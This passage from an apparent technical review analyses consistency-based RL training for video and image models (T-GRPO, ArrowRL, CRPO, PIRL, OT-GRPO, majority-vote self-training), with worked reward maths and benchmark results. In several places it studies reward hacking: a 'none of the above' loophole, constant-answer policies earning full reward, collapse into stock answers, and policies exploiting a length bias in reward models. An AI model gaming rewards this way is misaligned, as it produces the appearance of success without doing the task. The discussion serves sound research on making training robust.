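Even so, T-GRPO beat plain GRPO on all six benchmarks in the original study, by 1.3 to 2.9 points. A second model classified 75.0% of the T-GRPO model's responses to questions about time as using temporal reasoning, compared with 60.2% of the GRPO model's. When Du and colleagues reimplemented T-GRPO without the length bonus, it still beat GRPO by 1.6 points on their main test. If the bonus cancels, the two algorithms are almost identical in that comparison, and the difference is probably chance variation between training runs. The original gains could also be chance variation.

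ArrowRL, from Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, plays the video backwards instead. The model answers the reversed video once, and each rollout for the original video earns a bonus for differing from that answer:

$$r_i = \text{Sim}(o_i, o^*) + \alpha\,\bigl(1 - \text{Sim}(o_i, \tilde o)\bigr).$$

Here $o_i$ is the rollout's answer, $o^*$ the target answer, $\tilde o$ the answer to the reversed video, and Sim a similarity between 0 and 1. In one example, the model said the reversed clip showed a person picking up a piece of cheese. A rollout that said the original showed a person placing cheese on a table earned a difference score of 0.8, while one that only mentioned arranging cheese earned 0.6.

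For multiple-choice questions, similarity is 1 for the same option and 0 for a different one. If there are two options and the model picks the wrong one for the reversed video, every right answer earns the bonus and no wrong answer does, so the bonus cancels. With more options, some wrong answers also earn the bonus, so the advantages distinguish between wrong answers but still not between right ones.

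ArrowRL also turns the bonus off when the answer to the reversed video is close to the target, on the assumption that the question doesn't depend on the direction of time. But a model that ignores the direction of time will also give the target answer to both videos, so the rule removes the bonus even when the model may be using a shortcut.

These objections matter less for the original ArrowRL than Du and colleagues suggest. Only about 1,100 of its roughly 24,600 training examples were multiple-choice. The rest asked for open-ended answers or captions, which a language model graded for similarity, so the bonus varied between rollouts and did not cancel. In an ablation by Xue and colleagues, average accuracy on their own benchmark was 56.2% before training, 55.6% after training without the reverse bonus and 60.7% with it. Du and colleagues' comparison version checked answers by exact match,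 the setting where the bonus works worst, and scored slightly below plain GRPO.

### Normalizing in a different way

Another remedy is to keep the bonus and change the normalization. *GDPO* (2026) points out that GRPO gives the same advantages to a pair of rollouts with total rewards of 0 and 2 as to a pair with 0 and 1. It therefore normalizes each type of reward separately within the group, adds the results, and normalizes the sum across the batch of questions. Applying this to T-GRPO's bonus would double the advantages on questions where the model earned the bonus, relative to other questions in the batch. All right answers to the same question would still have the same advantage.

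*Incentivizing Temporal-Awareness in Egocentric Video Understanding Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also normalizes across the batch. Its method, TGPO, takes the model's most probable answer to a shuffled copy of the video and subtracts that answer's reward from the reward of every rollout. Normalizing within the group would cancel this subtraction, so normalizing across the batch is needed to preserve it, though doing so has a drawback.

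For example, a batch might contain two questions with four rollouts each. One question asks about a colour, and the model answers it correctly every time, even with the frames shuffled, so all four adjusted rewards are 0. The other asks about the order of events. The model answers it correctly three times out of four, but gets it wrong with the frames shuffled, so the adjusted rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Across the batch, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. The right answers about order therefore have an advantage of +1.29, while the right answers about colour have an advantage of −0.77, the same as the wrong answer about order. TGPO is intended to reduce the influence of questions that don't depend on time, but a negative advantage makes the right answers to those questions less probable. In the reported experiments, TGPO nevertheless outperformed earlier reinforcement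 learning methods on five benchmarks of first-person video.

### Labelling the questions in CRPO

CRPO uses two edits, mirroring the video and playing it backwards. Before training, the language model DeepSeek-R1 predicts whether each edit would change the correct answer to each question. Its input is the question, the options and the correct answer, without the video. These predictions determine which edit the trainer uses.

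| Label | What changes the answer | Edit used | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Reversal only | Reversal | 73.6% |
| Spatial | Mirroring only | Mirroring | 2.3% |
| Spatiotemporal | Either edit | One at random | 4.1% |
| Static | Neither edit | Either | 20.0% |

Du and colleagues relabelled 200 of the 21,165 questions by hand after watching the videos, and their labels matched the language model's on 188. Eight of the 12 disagreements were between "temporal" and "spatiotemporal". Du and colleagues regard these as borderline, because reversing the video is a valid edit under both labels. However, if the language model labels a question spatiotemporal when it is really temporal, the trainer will mirror the video half the time and reward the model being trained for changing an answer that is still right.

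The audit also provides little evidence about the rare labels. A random sample of 200 would contain only about five spatial questions and eight spatiotemporal ones, so eight disagreements involving the spatiotemporal label is a lot.

Some labelling errors seem tolerable. When the researchers corrupted 10% of the labels, pair accuracy on their main test fell only from 54.8% to 54.2%. With 20% corrupted, it fell to 51.4%.

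### Two sets of rollouts, two rewards

For each video question, the model produces eight rollouts from the original video and eight from the altered one. Suppose the original shows someone opening a door, the altered video plays it in reverse, and the question asks what the person is doing. The trainer has "opening" as the correct answer for the original, and the label "temporal" implies that this answer is wrong for the reversed video.

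Let $c_i$ be 1 if rollout $i$ answers the original correctly. Let $b_j$ be 1 if rollout $j$ responds to the edit as it should, which means giving any answer other than "opening" in this case. For a static question, $b_j$ is 1 if the rollout keeps the original answer. The rewards are

$$R_i^{\text{orig}} = c_i + \lambda c_i \bar b + f_i, \qquad R_j^{\text{alt}} = w\,(b_j + \lambda b_j \bar c + f_j),$$

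where $\bar c$ and $\bar b$ are the group averages and $f$ is a reward for using the required format. Du and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.3 and $w$ to 0.5. If six rollouts are right on the original and two change their answer for the reversed video, a right answer to the original earns 1 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 1.075, plus the format reward. A changed answer to the reversed video earns 0.5 × (1 + 0.3 × 0.75) = 0.6125, plus half the format reward.

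The trainer needs a correct answer only for the original video, so for the reversed video of the door, "painting" receives the same reward as "closing". The pairwise scoring of Uscidda and colleagues doesn't need any correct answers.

Sometimes none of the listed options fits the altered video, so the researchers added "none of the above" during training. This option is always wrong for the original video and for static questions, but it counts as a changed answer for other questions about the altered video. Without it, training would reward the model for picking one of several wrong options. That probably explains why removing it reduced accuracy on MVBench, a general video benchmark, from 68.6% to 63.7%, below the untrained model's 67.5%.

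The "none of the above" option creates a loophole. A model could choose it whenever a video looks reversed, perhaps because smoke is flowing back into a chimney, and earn full reward without working out what the video shows. Static questions don't close the loophole, because a model can usually recognize them from the wording, as DeepSeek-R1 did. In practice, the model chose the option for about 25% of the altered videos, with no upward trend, and for only a few percent of the originals. The researchers also left the option out of their tests, so a model that relied on it would gain nothing there.

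Finally, CRPO computes the advantages by subtracting the mean reward separately for the original and altered videos, then dividing all 16 results by one shared standard deviation. With separate standard deviations, the weight $w$ would cancel because it multiplies every reward for the altered video. Both relation bonuses, the terms that contain $\lambda$, would also cancel.

### Does CRPO's own bonus cancel?

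Within each set of eight rollouts, the relation bonus is still the same for every rollout that earns it. The shared standard deviation prevents the bonus from cancelling completely, but the bonus can only change the balance between the two sets. When every rollout uses the right format, the bonus multiplies the differences among the original rollouts by $1+\lambda \bar b$ and those among the altered rollouts by $1+\lambda \bar c$. These factors cancel if $\bar b = \bar c$ or if all the rewards in one of the sets are the same.

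In the example with six right answers and two changed ones, the advantages are as follows.

| Rollout | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Original, right | +0.73 | +0.71 |
| Original, wrong | −2.19 | −2.13 |
| Reversed, answer changed | +1.10 | +1.21 |
| Reversed, answer unchanged | −0.37 | −0.40 |

The bonus gives somewhat more weight to the set on which the model is doing worse. With $\lambda = 0.3$, it can change the balance by a factor of at most 1.3. It does not favour one right answer over another, although Du and colleagues describe it as encouraging the two predictions to be jointly consistent.

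$b_j$ carries new information because it differs between rollouts. If two of eight rollouts change their answer for the reversed video, GRPO can reinforce those two. The altered video can also provide a training signal when the original provides none, for example when all eight answers to the original are right. Du and colleagues found that fewer groups had zero advantages under CRPO than under the other methods.

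### Results on paired videos

To test CRPO, Du and colleagues built DyBench, a set of 1,507 pairs of videos. The two videos in a pair show the same scene and share a question, but have different correct answers. In some pairs, the question is about a reversible action, such as opening or closing, and one video is the other played backwards. In others, the question is which way something is moving, and one video is a mirror image of the other. In the rest, the question is which of two events came first, and the videos join the same two segments in opposite orders.

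Random guessing would get 13.3% of the pairs right. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 71.7% with the full videos but only 6.8% with a single frame and 6.1% with no video, so static cues help little.

The table gives pair accuracy in percent for Qwen3-VL-4B, the smaller of the two models that the researchers trained.

| Training | All pairs | Reversible actions | Direction of movement | Order of events |
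|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 64.3 | 18.0 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 48.2 | 67.3 | 19.0 | 56.0 |
| GRPO, twice the rollouts | 50.2 | – | – | – |
| T-GRPO | 49.8 | 68.3 | 21.8 | 57.0 |
| ArrowRL | 47.5 | 66.4 | 17.2 | 57.0 |
| CRPO | 54.8 | 77.7 | 21.0 | 62.7 |

Plain GRPO improved pair accuracy by 2.8 points. With twice the rollouts, it improved pair accuracy by 4.8 points, about half of CRPO's gain. Rewarding only the final answer therefore made this model slightly more sensitive to changes in the video. GRPO with twice the rollouts is the fair comparison for CRPO, which also generates twice as many answers per video question. CRPO beat it by 4.6 points on DyBench and 2.7 on TimeBlind, another benchmark of paired videos. On the 8-billion-parameter model, CRPO scored 58.1% on DyBench, compared with 52.4% for GRPO and 54.5% for T-GRPO.

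CRPO training included no videos with rearranged segments, yet the resulting model did best on the order of events. This is good evidence that the model learned more than how to recognize the training edits, although the skill is closely related to one of them, since playing a video backwards also reverses the order of events. Plain GRPO also produced nearly half of the gain over the untrained model.

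Performance improved least on the direction of movement, where T-GRPO did slightly better than CRPO. This may be because the trainer used mirroring to change the answer on only about 4% of the video questions, namely those labeled spatial and roughly half of those labeled spatiotemporal. The results therefore provide much more evidence about reversal than about mirroring, the edit that would test whether a model knows that the boy is left of the cat.

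The choice of method made less difference on general benchmarks. CRPO raised the 4B model's accuracy from 62.2% to 63.0% on VideoMME and from 67.5% to 68.6% on MVBench. GRPO with twice the rollouts scored slightly lower than CRPO on VideoMME, at 62.3%, but higher on MVBench, at 70.2%.

### Which part of CRPO does the work?

The ablations on the 4B model support the analysis of cancellation, with one puzzling exception.

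| Version of CRPO | DyBench pair accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 54.8 |
| No mirroring | 53.2 |
| No relation bonus | 51.2 |
| No reversal | 50.7 |
| No "none of the above" option | 50.1 |
| No updates from altered videos | 48.8 |

In the last version, the model still answers the altered videos, but those answers only determine the bonus for right answers to the originals. The bonus should then cancel, leaving little more than plain GRPO. This version scores 48.8%, close to plain GRPO's 48.2%.

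Removing the relation bonus lowered performance by 3.6 points, which is puzzling because the bonus only adjusts the balance between the two sets of rollouts. If that balance mattered this much, changing $w$ should matter even more, since raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 more than doubles the relative weight of the altered videos. But Du and colleagues found only modest differences between these settings. They also found only modest differences between values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5, even though at 0.1 the bonus can change the balance by at most 10%.

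The bonus may help because it adapts to each question, which a fixed $w$ can't do, but chance is at least as likely to explain the difference in scores. GRPO, T-GRPO and the version without updates from altered videos should all behave almost identically, yet their scores ranged from 48.2% to 49.8%. Differences of one or two points may therefore mean nothing, and a single 3.6-point difference is not strong evidence. The evidence for training on the altered videos is stronger, because CRPO beat GRPO on two benchmarks when both used the same number of rollouts.

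### The cost of paired rollouts

CRPO doubles the number of rollouts for each video question from 8 to 16, and the trainer computes updates from all of them. Text and image examples, which make up about 60% of the training set, still use ordinary GRPO with eight rollouts. This raises the total number of rollouts by about 38%, but the extra ones are all for video, which takes more compute to process. Du and colleagues trained on 32 Nvidia H20 processors. Labelling the questions adds a single pass before training, and the finished model needs no extra compute to run.

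The earlier methods use less computation than CRPO. T-GRPO originally added four shuffled rollouts per question, and ArrowRL and TGPO add one response each. None of these methods updates the model on the extra responses, which saves computation but leaves out the part of CRPO that seems to matter most.

### Penalizing differences between answer distributions

Putting the consistency condition outside the reward also avoids cancellation. Prompt-Invariant RLVR (PIRL), from *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), does this for questions about images, with edits that change the wording of the instructions but not the correct answer.

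Their condition compares whole distributions of answers. Let $P_\tau$ be the distribution of the model's final answers when the prompt has wording $\tau$. For wordings $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ drawn from a chosen set, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1,\tau_2}\bigl[D(P_{\tau_1}\,\|\,P_{\tau_2})\bigr] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $D$ is a divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. With the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and a reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on the final answer, the average reward under two wordings then differs by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ on average. For example, if a model answers "yes" 90% of the time with one wording and 80% with another, the divergence is about 0.037. This guarantees that the rewards differ by no more than 0.14, and the actual difference is 0.10.

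Like the cropping test, this condition can't rule out a policy that always gives the same answer. Tang and colleagues note that this answer can even be wrong. The reward for correct answers has to rule out such a policy.

Training encourages this condition indirectly, by scoring the model's answers to altered prompts. The trainer first picks one of five templates for the instructions. It then searches for a small change to the instructions' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model) that lowers the reward. The search takes four steps, with four rollouts per step. The model then produces 16 rollouts from the altered prompt, and the trainer scores them against the known answer, which the changes to the instructions should not affect.

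The score is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer in the required format, and −1 if the program finds no answer. A model that judges meaning adds a small term to this score. Like *GDPO*, PIRL normalizes the two parts separately before combining them.

Finally, the trainer adds a consistency penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_t^{\text{altered}}\,\|\,p_t^{\text{clean}}\bigr).$$

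This penalty compares the model's next-token probabilities under the altered and clean prompts at each of the $T$ tokens in a response. The trainer treats the clean probabilities as fixed, so the penalty pulls the altered ones towards them. The penalty is part of the loss, not the reward, so it doesn't go through GRPO's normalization, where it could cancel out. However, it compares tokens rather than final answers, so it can also discourage harmless differences in wording between responses that reach the same answer. Tang and colleagues leave open whether reducing this penalty also reduces the divergence between answers.

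They tested the trained models with up to 15 templates. The table shows the average change in accuracy across seven benchmarks, in percentage points, from the usual template to the varied ones.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| GRPO | −2.9 | −1.3 |
| GRPO with five templates | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| PIRL | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Plain GRPO made both models more dependent on the wording, which suggests that training on one template had reinforced habits tied to it. On DyBench, however, GRPO slightly improved sensitivity to the video, so outcome-only training evidently doesn't affect every shortcut in the same way.

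PIRL removed most of the loss, but varying the templates alone removed more than half of it on the 7B model. Tang and colleagues did not test a version that removed only the consistency penalty, so their ablation on three exam benchmarks doesn't show that the penalty accounts for the rest. Training with varied templates and the new reward left accuracy unchanged under the test templates. Adding the search for harmful changes turned this into a gain of 0.6 points, but they treat differences below about 1.5 points as inconclusive. The search increased training time by about 25% over plain GRPO on the 7B model.

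## Can consistency replace correct answers in training?

The methods described so far use consistency alongside a correct answer to the original question. Uscidda and colleagues instead trained models without correct answers. They used spatial questions such as "Is the boy left of the cat?" and rewarded the models when their answers for a photograph and its altered copy were related as the alteration required. These models came within three percentage points of models trained on correct answers. On yes-or-no questions, however, the best version of the method works much like a vote among the model's own answers, and training on such votes can also reinforce a model's mistakes.

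### From pairs of answers to rewards

The reward comes from a consistency verifier, which scores a pair of answers 1 if they are related as the edit implies and 0 otherwise. GRPO needs a reward for each rollout, but this verifier scores pairs. The trainer therefore samples $K$ rollouts for each version of the question and scores every pairing of an answer to the original with an answer to the edited version, which gives a $K$-by-$K$ matrix. Suppose $K$ is 4, the boy is on the left in the original, and the copy is a mirror image, so the two answers should differ. Suppose also that three of the four answers to the original are right, but only two of the four answers to the mirror image are.

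| | Mirror 1: no | Mirror 2: no | Mirror 3: yes | Mirror 4: yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1: yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Original 2: yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Original 3: yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Original 4: no | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Uscidda and colleagues compared three ways of reducing this matrix to one reward per rollout. Random pairing matches the rollouts in the order the model produced them. Here the four pairs score 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the last pair earns its reward even though both answers are wrong.

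Averaging compares each rollout for one version with all the rollouts for the other version. Every answer to the original then scores 0.5, because the answers to the mirror image are evenly split. Right and wrong answers to the original get the same reward, so they provide no training signal.

Minimal pairing uses the matching with the lowest total score, so it pairs equal answers wherever it can. This gives two pairs of "yes" and one pair of "no", leaving one "yes" for the original and one "no" for the mirror image. These last two answers are both correct, and they are the only ones rewarded.

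The trainer gives both members of a pair the same reward and updates the model on both sets of rollouts. Finding the lowest-scoring matching is an optimal transport problem, so Uscidda and colleagues call their algorithm OT-GRPO. Matching adds less than 1.5% to training time.

### What guessing earns

If the model guesses at random, any given pair of answers differs half of the time. When the two answers should differ, random pairing and averaging therefore both give an expected reward of 0.5.

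For minimal pairing, let $S$ and $S'$ be the numbers of "yes" answers on the two sides. Once the matching has paired off all the equal answers it can, $|S-S'|$ rollouts remain on each side, and these have to form differing pairs. The average reward is therefore $|S-S'|/K$. Each count has variance $K/4$, so their difference has variance $K/2$ and is roughly normal for large $K$. The mean absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is its standard deviation times $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, which gives

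$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{\mathbb{E}|S-S'|}{K} \approx \frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{K}{2}}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi K}}.$$

A guesser earns about 0.20 with $K=8$, the value used in the experiments, and would earn about 0.10 with $K=32$. The result is the same when the answers should match.

Minimal pairing is less effective against a constant answer. Uscidda and colleagues apply each edit with probability 0.5, so the two answers should differ in about half the pairs, and a policy that always says "yes" earns 0.5 on average. Guessing earns the same under random pairing, but less than half as much under minimal pairing.

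### A vote over two versions

With two possible answers, minimal pairing is equivalent to a vote. The vote pools the $K$ answers to the original with the $K$ answers to the copy, which are first reversed if the pair should differ. If the more common answer appears $M$ times in the pool, minimal pairing rewards $M-K$ pairs, and both pooled answers in each rewarded pair are the more common one. The example's pool has five votes for "yes" and three for "no", so one pair earns a reward.

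Training therefore rewards only right answers if most of the pooled answers are right, and only wrong answers if most are wrong. In the second case, a reversed policy earns full reward.

### Results on spatial questions

Uscidda and colleagues trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which accepts images and text. Each run lasted 500 steps on one of four true-or-false tasks: judging which of two objects is further left, closer to the camera, bigger, or closer to a third object. Each task had about 4,800 to 7,700 training questions about photographs from SUN RGB-D, a collection of indoor scenes. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on held-out indoor questions.

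| Model | Before training | Trained on consistency | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 58.2 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| 7B | 63.4 | 76.8 | 79.6 |

Training on consistency alone produced more than 80% of the gain from training on correct answers. The 7B model reached 74.7% with random pairing and 75.8% with averaged pairing, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on minimal pairing.

Training on one task also helped with the others. With consistency training, the 7B model gained an average of 9.2 points on tasks it had not trained on, compared with 10.1 points when trained on correct answers. Depth transferred best and left-right orientation worst. On KITTI, a set of outdoor driving scenes absent from training, consistency training improved accuracy by 14.7 points on the same task and 10.5 on different ones, compared with 15.6 and 10.9 for training on correct answers.

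Some of the paper's averages differ from one comparison to another. In the transfer comparison, training on correct answers improves accuracy on the same task by 14.3 points, but the main results imply 16.2. The pairing comparison gives a transfer gain of 11.7 points for minimal pairing, instead of 9.2. Averaging gains 10.3 points, which falls between those two figures, so it is uncertain whether minimal pairing transfers better. Training on consistency and training on correct answers give similar results with either set of figures.

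In a longer run of 2,000 steps on all four tasks together, the 7B model reached 83.8% accuracy when trained for consistency and 86.5% when trained on correct answers. Uscidda and colleagues then flipped some of the correct answers at random. Training on these answers lowered accuracy to 84.1% with 10% flipped, 82.6% with 20% and 76.4% with 40%. Consistency training uses no labels, so the flips don't affect it, and it was more accurate at 20% and 40%.

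Uscidda and colleagues also compared this run with seven models from two earlier projects, Visual Jigsaw and SSL4RL, which used training tasks that need no labels, such as reassembling a cut-up image. The best of these models scored about 80%, and several scored below the untrained model's 60.6%. This comparison favours the new method, because they used the published models without training them on the indoor questions. They did not compare the method with majority-vote training, the most obvious alternative.

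The reward needs no labels, but Uscidda and colleagues still relied on annotations to prepare the data, using 3D measurements of each scene to exclude ambiguous questions. Anyone without such measurements would need another way to exclude them.

### Training on the majority answer

Majority-vote training samples several answers to one unaltered question and uses the most common one as the label. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied it to test questions without using the correct answers. The model produces 64 responses to each question to determine the label. The trainer then scores 32 of those responses, giving each a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

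Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one, even if it makes up much less than half of the responses.

The reward itself is easier to exploit than a consistency reward. The table shows the average reward for four simple policies on yes-or-no questions, with eight rollouts per version. Half the pairs should have matching answers, and half should have different answers.

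| Policy | Majority vote | Random pairing or averaging | Minimal pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always yes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guesses | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

A model can get full reward from majority voting by giving the same answer to every question, and in long runs models do roughly this. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,400 competition problems. Accuracy on other tests at first rose as fast as it did in training with correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by a stock answer that hardly depended on the question.

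In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with five rewards based on a model's agreement with itself or its confidence. Tuning only delayed the fall, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They also trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding responses to which the model assigned high probability. In 22 cases, training strengthened the initial answer, whether right or wrong.

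### Why more problems can make it worse

The number of training problems had a surprising effect. In 600-step runs, He and colleagues found that majority-vote training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the reward rose while the labels became less accurate. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a model in which every problem has two possible answers. If $z_i$ is the log-odds of one answer to problem $i$, then on average

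$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $N$ is the number of problems, and $F(z_i)$ is the push from voting towards the answer the model already favours. $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly a shared tendency, such as a preference for "yes", affects each answer. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training, but the second term doesn't. With many problems, a slight shared preference therefore has time to grow before the model settles on separate answers, and it can then determine all of them.

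In a small transformer, Ding prevented the collapse by removing this common direction from the output layer, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But the theory predicted which runs would collapse no more accurately than assuming that every run would.

Pairs whose answers should differ ought to give some of the same protection. If the model becomes more likely to say "yes" to both pictures, the two counts of "yes" rise together and their difference doesn't grow, so a shared preference for "yes" earns nothing. The 2,000-step run by Uscidda and colleagues ended with high accuracy, although it was longer than the majority-vote runs that collapsed. This is only weak evidence of protection because the tasks and models were different.

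Pairs that should match offer no such protection. Another of their experiments trained the 7B model to count objects, with answers from 2 to 5 and only edits that leave the count unchanged. The model scored 68.3% with consistency and 68.8% with correct answers, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. But a model that always answers "3" earns the full consistency reward and would score 71% if the four counts were equally common, so the result is no evidence that consistency taught the model to count.

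The untrained model scored 0.1% on counting, which suggests that it rarely gave a usable answer. Every run also rewarded the required format, so some of the improvement on the true-or-false tasks may also come from learning that format. Uscidda and colleagues did not train a model on the format reward alone.

### Do wrong votes always do harm?

A wrong vote on one question needn't make the model worse, because each update combines many questions. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) measured how individual answers contribute to an update. With 64 or more questions per update, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In the first update of one run, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

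The effect of wrong labels depended on whether the errors followed a pattern. Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine between the update from wrong labels and the update from correct labels, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. When they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, the cosine stayed at about 1. When they reversed the same share by a rule, marking long correct responses as wrong and short incorrect ones as right, it fell to 0.29. The errors from majority voting resembled the random ones.

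This agrees with Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, in which wrong answers spread only if the verifier accepted the same wrong answer everywhere. It also supports Uscidda and colleagues' suggestion that real labelling errors, which tend to be related, would hurt training on labels more than their random flips did.

Wilson and colleagues followed training for only 20 steps, well short of the usual point of collapse. By then, majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voted labels and to 84.5% with correct ones. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that, later in training, the accuracy of the voted labels kept falling before performance collapsed, and that leaving out the wrong labels kept training stable. So wrong votes may largely cancel out at first but still cause the collapse once they become more frequent or more alike.

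### When the model starts out wrong

The lowest starting average on the true-or-false tasks was the 3B model's 58.2%, above the 50% expected from guessing. Uscidda and colleagues argue that the models already have the necessary spatial abilities and that consistency training brings them out. If so, a model without those abilities should gain much less.

Average accuracy doesn't determine whether a model is good enough to train on its own majority answers. Suppose a model has a 58% chance of answering each question correctly. With 16 pooled answers, the majority is right on 66% of questions, wrong on 18% and tied on the rest, so training mostly pushes towards right answers. Another model is always right on 58% of the questions and always wrong on the others. Its votes are unanimous, so every rollout in a group earns the same reward and training changes nothing. If its wrong answers are only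 nearly unanimous, training makes them more so.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes votes that are wrong because the sample is small from votes that are wrong because the model prefers the wrong answer. More rollouts would help with the first kind of error but not the second. The second kind probably becomes more common on hard questions, since *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty.

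The best evidence on weak starting models comes from majority-vote training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen and Llama models with 1,024 training questions. Only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining improved. Qwen2.5-3B made temporary gains on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as its responses converged on a single output. In a study by He and colleagues, the majority-vote rewards for the base Llama 3.1 8B were useless by step 40, while those for a small Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed more than 80% accurate. Across seven models, those that collapsed sooner also gained less from training on correct answers, so weak starting models do worse with either kind of reward.

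Zuo and colleagues had more success with weak models. Their training raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500, while Rahman and colleagues found no improvement for the same model on the same test. This may be because Zuo and colleagues trained on the 500 test questions, while Rahman and colleagues trained on other problems. Even training on the test questions helped little when the model could answer almost none of them. Mistral-Nemo went from 0.8% to 0% on the AIME.

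Rahman and colleagues also found a way to prepare a weak model for majority-vote training. They first trained the base version of Llama 3.2 3B to imitate written reasoning on 43,500 mathematics problems, after which majority-vote training improved it modestly. Further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text made the gains much larger. Imitating only the final solutions to the same problems did not work, with or without the extra pretraining. The model therefore needed some ability to reason before majority-vote training could improve it.

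None of these experiments used altered copies, which can split a vote that would otherwise be unanimously wrong, as with a model that always says "yes". But the copies don't help with errors that stay consistent across every edit. Suppose a model takes "left of the boy" to mean the boy's own left, and the boy is facing the camera. Its answers are the reverse of the intended ones, even when someone mirrors the picture or swaps the names.

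Uscidda and colleagues describe a less obvious mistake. Before training, the 7B model compared the distances of a desk and a chair partly by their height in the picture, since lower objects are often closer. This gave a wrong answer, and the trained model corrected it. However, mirroring, cropping and recolouring all leave the lower object lower, so a model that judged every distance by height would have earned full reward. It would also make the same kind of mistake on many questions, and Wilson and colleagues found that such shared errors do not cancel out.

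One could train a model for consistency on questions it initially gets right less than half the time, and check whether accuracy falls. Uscidda and colleagues report only averages, which don't show how training changed each model's answers to the questions it first got wrong. Without labels, a trainer couldn't detect a fall in accuracy, because the reward would rise whether accuracy rose or fell. Shafayat and colleagues suggest keeping a small labelled set to decide when to stop majority-vote training, and the same set could show whether a model is becoming consistently wrong.

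## What if the reward model itself relies on shortcuts?

Uscidda and colleagues did not need correct answers because a program can compare "yes" with "no". A request such as "Explain inflation to a ten-year-old" has no short answer to compare, so developers usually score responses with a reward model. But a reward model can also learn a shortcut, and a policy may then get a higher reward by exploiting that shortcut than by writing a better response.

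### Learning a score from comparisons

The training data for a reward model consist of prompts with two responses each, and a person or another model has marked which response is better. The reward model gives each response a score $r(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. Most developers train it with a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one, the margin between them and the loss are

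$$m = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

Here $\sigma(m)$ is the predicted probability that a person prefers $y^+$. If both responses have the same score, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

The loss depends only on the margin between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, whatever produced it. *RRM* (2024) points out that if 80% of the preferred responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. A model that uses only which response is longer minimizes its loss by scoring the longer one $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ higher, which lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.50 without any information about quality.

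A reward model that can recognize quality may still use length. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which a hidden factor raises both the quality and the length of responses, while preferences depend on quality alone. The reward model, a linear regression, receives the exact length but only a noisy measure of quality. It gives length a weight of about 0.53, because length carries information about quality that the noisy measure misses. This is reasonable for predicting preferences in the data, where longer responses are better on average, but it becomes a fault once a policy can lengthen its responses without improving them.

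Training a policy against such a reward model then rewards length. If eight rollouts are equally good, their scores differ only because of cues like length, and GRPO's normalization turns even small score differences into advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

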